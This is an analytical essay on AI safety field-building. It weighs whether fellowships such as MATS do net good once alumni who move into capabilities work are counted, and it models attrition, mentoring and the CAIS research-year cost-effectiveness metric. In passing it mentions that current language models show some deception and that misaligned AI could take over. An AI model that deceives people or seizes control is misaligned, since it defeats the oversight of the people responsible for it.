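The ratio is the right measure only under particular assumptions. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of capabilities research, and what matters is how much safety research people finish before then. If every researcher on each side produces a constant amount per year, *C* capabilities researchers reach the danger point after a time proportional to 1/*C*. In that time, *S* safety researchers produce an amount proportional to

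*S* / *C*

In the commenter's example, safety research per year rises by 50% and the time available falls by about 5%, so the field finishes 43% more research before the danger point.

Capabilities research also depends on computing power, so 5% more researchers would probably speed it up by less than 5%. With the square-root formula that Cotra used, the speed-up would be about 2.5%, which strengthens the case for training. But 50% more safety researchers might not produce 50% more safety research, because the field is short of senior people to supervise newcomers. Some safety measures, such as new laws, also take years however many people work on them. And research reduces risk only if AI companies use it, and a headcount doesn't measure whether they do.

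### When a programme breaks even

A more direct approach is to compare the good and the harm per person. Let *v* be the good that one person does in safety work and *h* the harm that one person does in capabilities work. A programme helps on balance when

(number in safety) × *v* > (number in capabilities) × *h*

MATS alumni hold eight safety roles for every capabilities role, so the programme helps on balance unless one capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as one safety hire does good.

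The threshold depends on which jobs count as safety work. The table below classifies 100 MATS alumni in the four ways, assuming the same mix of jobs as before. The 10 people who work on something else count toward neither side.

| Classification | In safety | In capabilities | Programme helps if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: stated aim | 85 | 5 | 17*v* |
| MATS's own | 80 | 10 | 8*v* |
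| Stricter: daily task | 67 | 23 | 2.9*v* |
| Strictest: main effect of the employer | 52 | 38 | 1.4*v* |

If one capabilities researcher does about as much harm as one safety researcher does good, the programme helps on balance in every row of the table. In the discussion of Bergal's post, a member of MATS guessed that one typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 typical capabilities researchers, and added that a figure of 10 wouldn't be crazy. With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the good would be 80 times the harm if the figure is 10, and 800 times if it is 100.

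Both figures are judgements. The member gave no calculation, and MATS has an interest in the answer. The figures also describe *typical* capabilities researchers, and a MATS graduate who moves to capabilities work may not be typical. The clearest case among the alumni surveyed in 2024 was someone on Anthropic's pretraining team, whose work matters far more to AI progress than most work on image generation. If such a person does as much harm as 50 typical capabilities researchers, and one safety researcher offsets 10 typical ones, then *h* is five times *v*. The programme still helps on balance under MATS's own classification, but not under either of the stricter ones.

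The good done by safety researchers is just as uncertain. Another commenter distinguished between methods that make present-day models behave and methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. The first kind could speed up AI without leading to the second. On that view, some people in "safety" jobs should be counted as doing harm. The commenter once held an extreme version of this view but no longer does. If half of the eight safety hires did such work, and each did as much harm as a capabilities hire, the threshold would fall from 8*v* to 0.8*v*.

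The harm could also be smaller than it looks. The commenter who made up the headcounts pointed out that capabilities researchers who know about AI risk may be more willing to switch to safety if new evidence alarms them. They may also misuse what they learned about alignment, but the commenter thought the overall effect was probably good.

### People who would have gone anyway

A programme deserves credit or blame only for what would not have happened without it. Let *a* be the share of its safety hires who would otherwise have stayed out of safety work, and *b* the share of its capabilities hires who would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities work. The rule becomes

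(number in safety) × *a* × *v* > (number in capabilities) × *b* × *h*

Kidd argued in 2023 that *b* was low. The typical MATS fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so most would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and required applicants to engage with difficult questions about AI safety, partly to deter people who only wanted a way into the industry. Kidd still worried that access to scientists at the leading labs would attract such people, who would take places from applicants who cared about the risks. That danger has probably grown, since mentors now put more weight on machine-learning skill.

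But *a* may be low too. MATS asked fellows in one winter cohort what they might have done without the programme, and let them give several answers. Independent alignment research without a mentor was the most common answer, at 24%, and 21% chose a job at a technology company outside alignment. So some fellows would have worked on alignment that winter anyway, though perhaps less well.

The two shares matter as much as the ratio of jobs:

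| Safety hires who would have stayed out (*a*) | Capabilities hires who would have stayed out (*b*) | Programme helps if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40*v* |
| 50% | 50% | 8*v* |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6*v* |

All of these shares are illustrative. The 10% in the last row matches 80,000 Hours' guess about BlueDot's effect on its students. MATS's own standard for judging its work is "counterfactual, marginal impact", not raw counts of outcomes.

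The good or harm a hire does is only the difference between that person and whoever the employer would have hired instead. This difference may be larger in safety jobs than in capabilities jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but only a few suitable ones, who tend to receive several offers. The second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best, and some posts stay empty. AI companies can pay some employees millions of dollars, so they should find it easier to hire a close substitute. This is a good argument for training exceptional people, but a weaker one for training the average fellow, who competes for junior posts with many others of similar ability.

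### Rare people and the founding of the labs

Comparisons between typical researchers leave out the people with the largest effects. Suppose a programme sends 800 graduates into safety work, where each does 1 unit of good, and 100 into capabilities, where each does 0.1 units of harm. The good outweighs the harm by 800 to 10. If one of the 100 instead founds a company that does 1,000 units of harm, the programme does more harm than good, even though the typical graduate's effect is the same. Safety work has outliers too, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Whether the programme helps on balance depends on the average effect, including the outliers, and a few hundred careers are too few to estimate that reliably.

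This is why the history of the labs is a serious objection. A commenter in the same 2026 discussion argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, founded as a result of efforts to get people working on threats to human survival. The commenter wasn't sure the foundings should count, but thought that if they do, those efforts have probably been "strongly net negative to date".

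Much of the evidence concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about superintelligent AI long before most people took the risk seriously. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, a technology investor. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that he helped introduce the founders to their first funder. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who fears that a race to build AGI could soon cause human extinction, was another early investor in DeepMind. Salon (2024) argues that his money played a crucial part in starting that race.

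In February 2023, Sam Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai", as quoted by Smoking Robot (2023). Yudkowsky had been blaming people like Altman for putting humanity in danger, so Altman had reason to tease him and may have exaggerated. Safety research has a clearer link to Anthropic, whose founders included the leaders of OpenAI's safety work.

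Introducing a company to an investor is very different from running a research fellowship, though. The objection applies best to recruitment in the widest sense, including anything that persuaded talented or wealthy people to take AGI seriously. The objection also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If DeepMind would have found another investor a year later, the introduction sped things up by a year at most.

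Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. People now trying to decide what to do about AI can draw on a community that has worried about it publicly for years and tried to solve the problem for altruistic reasons. Habryka thinks this may outweigh the harm from acceleration, but he also called it "pretty plausible", though not obvious, that the total effect so far is strongly negative.

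Bergal found the objection less persuasive, for similar reasons. Anyone who blames recruitment for the labs should also credit it with the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, and Bergal suspects the world would be worse off if neither existed. Bergal thinks the labs did not speed up AI enough to deprive society of much useful preparation time, and that a world without the movement would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them.

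An invented example shows what they disagree about. Suppose early recruitment produced 1,000 safety researchers but brought dangerous AI forward from 20 years away to 10. The field would then have 10,000 researcher-years to prepare. Without the recruitment, 200 safety researchers would have had 4,000 researcher-years, so recruitment would have helped, but more than 500 would have had over 10,000, so it would have done harm. Governments and the public would also lose ten years, which counts against recruitment unless, as Bergal's argument implies, they would have wasted the time. Nobody can observe how many safety researchers there would have been or how much later the danger would have come, so history can't settle the argument.

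Bergal's other point matters more for a funder deciding on the next grant. AI now attracts so much money and talent from people with no interest in catastrophic risk that new recruits can speed it up far less than the early ones did. *AI safety undervalues founders* notes that frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold annually after the 2022 memo. If the number of capabilities researchers doubles in a year and the number of safety researchers grows by 25%, a 10:1 ratio becomes 16:1. The 500 people whom MATS sent to capabilities in the commenter's example would be a small part of that change. This argument is convincing for ordinary hires, but less so for another founder or a researcher with an important new idea, who could still have a large effect in a crowded industry.

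The agreement between Bergal and 80,000 Hours is weak evidence, because Bergal's employer funds 80,000 Hours and Bergal commented on its guide to the subject. Both acknowledge that recruitment can backfire. Bergal says it can misrepresent key ideas to the public, alienate potential allies and give power to people who make the field worse, and cites the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of the harm done. 80,000 Hours reports that some critics think the field has mainly sped up AI by drawing attention to AI's economic potential, or made political agreement harder by linking safety with liberal politics. It suggests that these critics should support only the work they believe in.

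Habryka also thinks funders should judge programmes separately, because some are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test is where a programme sends people. He distrusts programmes that mostly place people where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, and prefers those that place people in jobs that mainly reward helping others understand the situation accurately. By this test, two fellowships with the same retention rate could have opposite effects if one placed its graduates at frontier labs and the other at independent organisations.

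### What brought people into the field

Bergal's case for recruitment relies partly on a 2023 survey in which the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked 329 people to list, unprompted, the four most important influences on their careers. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours gives the figure as over 60% and describes the influences named as specific field-building projects.

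The most common answers were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%) and conferences on effective altruism (12%). Yudkowsky's writing came next, with 11%. Altman credits him with accelerating AGI, but Yudkowsky also brought many people into work on its risks. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS. The survey mainly recorded influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, so it gives little information about what a MATS fellowship does today.

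The respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included staff at AI labs and promising newcomers. Coefficient Giving found them in an ad hoc way, partly through the same kinds of organisation it was evaluating. They also knew Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Bergal acknowledges these problems and says the team tries to correct for them when using the data.

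Missing respondents are a larger problem for judging the overall effect. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, describes a similar survey of about 200 people in 2020 as mainly data about success stories. It captured very little about people who had started towards this kind of work and then turned away. Someone who joined a university group, learned machine learning and now trains models for a start-up would probably not have been invited. The survey could therefore detect much of the good that recruitment did but very little of the harm.

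Whether even the reported successes did good depends on one's view of the labs. OpenAI was in the second tier of positive influences in the 2020 survey, partly because its own employees rated it highly. People who think OpenAI made the world more dangerous would count some of that reported influence as harm.

Self-reports can show which programmes people remember and how they think those programmes changed their plans, but not what they would have done otherwise. Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person, since each respondent could name four influences.

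The stories Bergal collected are not a representative sample, but they show how widely the effect can vary. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. After advice from 80,000 Hours and a year of safety internships, he instead joined Anthropic and later moved to Google DeepMind. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. If Nanda would otherwise have gone into finance, the people who changed his mind can take credit for his whole career in safety. Six months is a twentieth of a ten-year career, but someone could list either kind of influence among their top four.

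## Does the stock of researchers still grow once losses are counted?

A group of trained researchers can shrink every year and still do more research than it did at the start if those who stay improve fast enough. If they improve by 15% a year, the group can lose up to 13% of its members each year before its total output falls. Nobody has measured this rate of improvement, and the yearly loss among MATS alumni could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on what counts as leaving. The graduates of a fellowship could therefore be a growing or a shrinking asset, though mentoring makes growth much more likely.

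### Break-even attrition

Let *a* be the share of a group that leaves safety work each year. Let *g* be the yearly growth in skill of those who stay, after subtracting whatever went out of date. To get next year's output, multiply this year's by

(1 − *a*)(1 + *g*)

The group keeps its value as long as this is at least 1, so the break-even attrition rate is

*a* = *g* / (1 + *g*)

In a cohort of 100 fellowship graduates, each person's yearly output at graduation counts as one unit. If that output grows at a rate *g* of 15% a year, anyone who stays for five years doubles it. All of these rates are illustrative.

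| Yearly attrition | People left after five years | Their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 156 |
| 10% | 59 | 119 |
| 20% | 33 | 66 |

At 10% attrition, 41 of the 100 have gone, but the other 59 do as much work as 119 beginners.

The 15% is a researcher's yearly gain in skill after depreciation. A researcher who gains 25% in skill each year and then loses 8% of the total ends up 15% ahead, because 1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15. If new AI systems made 20% of a researcher's skill obsolete each year, the researcher would have to gain 44% a year to end up equally far ahead. Faster change in AI therefore lowers the break-even attrition rate. If *g* is only 5%, that rate is just under 5%.

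For MATS alumni, the result depends on the definition of safety work. At the 11% yearly loss implied by MATS's own figures, 100 graduates would produce 112 units after five years. If people are classified by their daily tasks, the yearly loss is 18%, and the same 100 graduates would produce 75 units.

### Where constant rates mislead

People usually learn fastest at the start. If yearly growth in skill falls from 15% to 12%, 9%, 6% and then 3%, each researcher's output rises by 53% over five years instead of doubling. At 10% yearly attrition, the original 100 graduates then produce 91 units instead of 119, so the group has lost value.

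Attrition tends to slow down too. Kwiek and Szymula (2023), in *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, followed scientists in 38 countries and counted them as having left when they stopped publishing. About a third had left within five years and half within ten, or about 8% a year in the first five years and 6% a year in the next five. Both rates are below the 13% break-even rate, but older scientists probably improve by less than 15% a year, which would lower that threshold.

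The formula also assumes that those who leave are as productive as the average member. If they are *r* times as productive, the break-even rate becomes 13% divided by *r*. That is about 9% a year if leavers are 1.5 times as productive as the average, and 26% if they are half as productive. Deming and Noray found that the most able engineers left technical jobs soonest, which suggests a high *r*. Fellows who leave because no employer will hire them probably lower it. A retention rate based on headcount can't show which effect is larger.

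### Mentors and newcomers

Researchers who stay can also train others. Suppose that each year they bring in newcomers whose output equals a share *m* of their own, and that these newcomers then learn, leave and train others at the same rates. The yearly multiplier becomes

(1 − *a*)(1 + *g* + *m*)

If *m* is 10%, the break-even rate rises from 13% to 20%. At 10% attrition, the original 100 researchers and the people they trained produce 180 units after five years instead of 119. Only newcomers who would otherwise have stayed out of the field should count towards *m*, and we must subtract the research time their mentors gave up.

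Growth of this kind can't continue forever. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, thought an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, but he expected growth to level off once the easiest people to reach had joined. In AI safety, the limit is more likely to be the shortage of supervisors that MATS Research found. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, says that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. If so, the field could supervise more newcomers without waiting for more people to become senior scientists.

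To see how much more the loss of a mentor can cost than the loss of a beginner, take a newcomer who produces one unit a year and improves by 15% annually, and a senior researcher who produces three units and has stopped improving. Each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The senior researcher also trains one person a year who would not otherwise have joined. These trainees start work the following year, with the newcomer's output and rates, but don't train anyone themselves. If either of the two quits today, the field can expect to lose:

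| Who quits | Period | Own research | Trainees' research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 5 years | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Senior researcher | 5 years | 12.3 | 9.4 | 21.7 |
| Newcomer | 10 years | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Senior researcher | 10 years | 19.5 | 38.7 | 58.2 |

The senior researcher's departure means four times as much lost work over five years and five times as much over ten. Two-thirds of the ten-year loss is work by people the senior researcher would have trained.

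These numbers are invented, but economists have studied what happens when a field suddenly loses senior people. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the Nazi government's expulsion of mathematics professors to measure how much doctoral students depend on their teachers. Raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. Students continued to benefit long afterwards. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local department did not affect the output of established professors. If alignment works the same way, losing a good senior researcher does the most damage to the newcomers who work nearby.

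Established researchers can still become less productive when they lose a collaborator. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The average star had 47 co-authors, so the combined loss equals the output of two to four co-authors. Co-authors who worked on similar topics lost the most, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt them more than losing the star's connections.

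That study deliberately measured the effect on colleagues rather than trainees, so it leaves out mentoring. Death also ends all contact, while a researcher who moves from OpenAI to METR can still answer a former colleague's questions. Other people may also fill some of the gap. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star died, the star's collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published markedly more. The loss to a whole field can therefore be smaller than the loss among the star's collaborators.

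### Growth in the whole field

The field's technical staff grows by about 21% a year after losses, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. To grow that fast, employers would have to hire 31 people a year for every 100 on staff if attrition were 10%, or 41 if it were 20%.

The second field would be less experienced, though. If both patterns had continued for many years, first-year staff would make up about 26% of the field at 10% attrition and 34% at 20%. If skills grew by 15% a year, the average person would do the work of 1.8 newcomers in the first field and 1.4 in the second. Two fields with the same headcount and growth could therefore differ by a fifth in how much research they do.

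Experienced people are also being spread more thinly. The same analysis estimates that the number of technical organisations grows by 24% a year. If organisations grow in number faster than staff, the average one shrinks by about 2% a year, and each new one needs a leader.

### Counting research years

The most explicit earlier attempt to combine these factors is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned and published in 2023. The models estimate how much research a training programme or event will produce, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career. The definition assumes the work is as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading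 inputs.

The expected total for one participant is

*E* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *L*(*t*) *R*(*t*) *P*(*t*) *D*(*t*) *K*(*t*) d*t*

The integral adds up the 60 years after the programme starts. The terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Value of the person's type of job | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or doctoral student 0.1 |
| *A* | Research ability | 1 for the average machine-learning researcher |
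| *L* | Time spent on research | 1 for a full year |
| *R* | Relevance of the topic to safety | Adversarial robustness 1, hidden "trojan" behaviour 10, topics of little relevance 0 |
| *P* | Productivity compared with the person's peak | About 0.5 midway through a doctorate |
| *D* | Discount for later research | 0.8 after one year, 0.64 after two |
| *K* | Chance of still working in AI | Falls along an S-shaped curve |

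The Center calculated this total with and without the programme, then divided the difference by the cost. In its simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who would start in two years and work on adversarial robustness until year 60. Without the programme, they would all have worked on something irrelevant. If nothing is discounted and nobody leaves, each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten together add 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

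For real programmes, the Center added the other terms in stages. The last stage brought in productivity, the chance of staying in AI and the discount together:

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million before the last stage | After it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | 18,000 | 340 | About 50-fold |
| Student group at a top university | 2,800 | 140 | 20-fold |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 | About 50-fold |
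| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | 47,000 | 3,300 | 14-fold |
| Social event at NeurIPS | 394,000 | 29,000 | 14-fold |

For comparison, the Center estimated that paying one exceptional scientist to work on trojans for a year would produce 170 QARYs per $1 million. Stipends scored higher, the student group came close, and the summer course scored much lower. The conference events scored far higher than the rest because they reached established researchers for about $15 to $200 each.

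### Why later research counts for less

The Center valued research done next year at 20% less than research done today. It reasoned that new topics in machine learning often grow exponentially, so someone who joins when a topic has three researchers has far more influence than someone who joins when it has 300. It guessed that if interpretability had started a year earlier, the field would now have 20% more people. It considered a 30% discount plausible, and noted that the case for a high discount is stronger if powerful AI will arrive soon.

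Growth in the safety field gives some support to these rates. Suppose a researcher's value depends on their share of the field's total effort. If the field grows by 25% a year, a year of work done next year is worth 20% less than one done this year. At 40% growth, it is worth 29% less. But a researcher's work may remain just as useful as their share shrinks, especially if later research can address dangers that nobody has seen yet.

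The main argument against the discount is that the best safety research may require more advanced models and better concepts, which would make later work worth more. The Center gives the example of someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year. That person would trade a year of research today for only 0.23 years of research eight years from now, about when today's third-year undergraduates would finish a doctorate. Under the Center's discount, a year of research today would be worth six years of research then. The two views differ by a factor of 26 on the value of the same student.

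The Center replied that current language models already show some forms of deception, so studying them should help with later systems. It also argued that work on benchmarks and evaluations should remain useful even if developers change how they build AI.

Ord's 2014 essay suggests considering research and training separately. He argued that research on a distant danger could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, because people may pick the wrong problem or lack tools that will exist by then. Flexible resources, such as influence or people who can be persuaded to help, avoid much of this risk because they can be used wherever they turn out to be needed. Trained researchers are partly flexible too, since their experimental skills transfer better than any single result. When Ord wrote, surveyed experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040, which left much more time for that training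 to become useful.

### How much of the reduction comes from the discount

The Center's posts report the last three adjustments only as a combined step, but the Center for AI Safety identifies the discount as the most important reason for the drop in the value of its conference events. A simple calculation agrees. Suppose a researcher works at a steady rate until year 60 and apply only the discount:

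| Research starts | Undiscounted years | Value after discount | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 4.5 | 13-fold |
| In 2 years | 58 | 2.9 | 20-fold |
| In 8 years | 52 | 0.75 | 69-fold |

These reductions are close to the Center's, which are 14-fold for conference events, 20-fold for the student group and 50-fold for undergraduates. The match is partly coincidence, since few people do research for 60 years, but the discount alone could account for nearly all of the reduction.

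We can't say exactly how much each adjustment contributes, because the effect of each depends on the others. A 10% chance of leaving each year would reduce the value of a 60-year career by a factor of 6.3 without the discount, but by a factor of only 1.5 with it, because most of the years lost to attrition are already worth very little after discounting. About half of the discounted value of a career that starts now comes from its first three years. Someone using this model will therefore conclude that keeping researchers for decades hardly matters, even if nobody has shown that people rarely leave.

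### Guesses, departures and harm

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) calls its inputs "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". Staff chose most of them after brief thought and then adjusted them for consistency. The estimated benefit can differ more than a thousandfold between two reasonable views about which topics are relevant.

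The model attributes 150 QARYs to the social event, which cost $5,200. That estimate depends heavily on organisers' guesses about how many guests changed their research afterwards. One reader who checked the code calculated about half a QARY per person and found it surprisingly high. The Center itself recommended the better method of comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of similar people who did not attend.

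The model is even less suited to measuring attrition from safety work. *K* is the chance of staying in AI, so an alignment researcher who joins a pretraining team still counts as staying. The Center can lower the relevance of that person's work, and it assumed that some students move to less relevant topics after their doctorates. But the lowest relevance in its published examples is zero, so a move to capabilities work appears to count as no benefit rather than as harm. A researcher who moves into policy also stops producing QARYs, because the unit covers only research. The S-shaped curve used for *K* is doubtful too, because such curves normally begin with few departures, whereas Kwiek and Szymula found that scientists leave fastest in the first years.

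Allowing for harm can change the answer a great deal. In the Center's example with ten undergraduates, suppose that those who become scientists spend 80% of their careers in safety, 10% in capabilities and 10% on something else:

| Value of one year of capabilities work | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| −1 | 41 |
| −5 | 17 |
| −10 | −12 |

The programme breaks even at −8, the same ratio as among MATS alumni.

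Counting capabilities work as harmful can also raise a programme's estimated value. The table uses the Center's assumption that, without the programme, the students would have done AI research that neither helped nor hurt safety. If they would all have done capabilities work instead, and each year of it has a value of −1, the programme prevents most of that harm as well as producing safety research. Its value then rises from 41 to 99 QARYs per $1 million.

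### If only the next three years matter

If powerful AI arrives in three years and research after that makes no difference, the ten undergraduates have time for only one year of research each. The output in the Center's example falls from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 1, while the scientist funded for a year still produces the full amount.

Fellowship graduates do better because they can start work at once. The next table gives the total output of 100 graduates, with skills growing by 15% a year and no mentoring:

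| Yearly attrition | First 3 years | First 5 years | First 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 329 | 601 | 1,538 |
| 10% | 311 | 536 | 1,173 |
| 20% | 277 | 426 | 707 |

The lowest attrition rate gives only 19% more research than the highest over three years, but more than twice as much over ten. If each additional fellow costs $40,800, as Kidd estimates, and attrition is 10%, training costs about $13,000 per unit of research over three years and $3,500 over ten. These figures exclude salaries, and they would be higher if some fellows would have done the work anyway.

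Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers. He lists training promising students among the projects that are usually worse than other options over three years but can be very valuable over longer periods. He recommends planning for a wide range of dates for powerful AI. His median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned, and he gives about a 10% chance that it arrives within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects powerful AI sooner, gave a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028.

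Suppose there is a 27% chance that only three years of work matter and a 73% chance that ten do. At 10% attrition, the expected output of 100 graduates is 940 units, 20% less than if ten years were certain. A funder impressed by the recent acceleration at Anthropic might raise the chance of the short case to 50%, and the reduction would then be 37%. Doubling attrition to 20% would reduce the ten-year total by 40%, so that funder has about as much reason to worry about retention as about running out of time.
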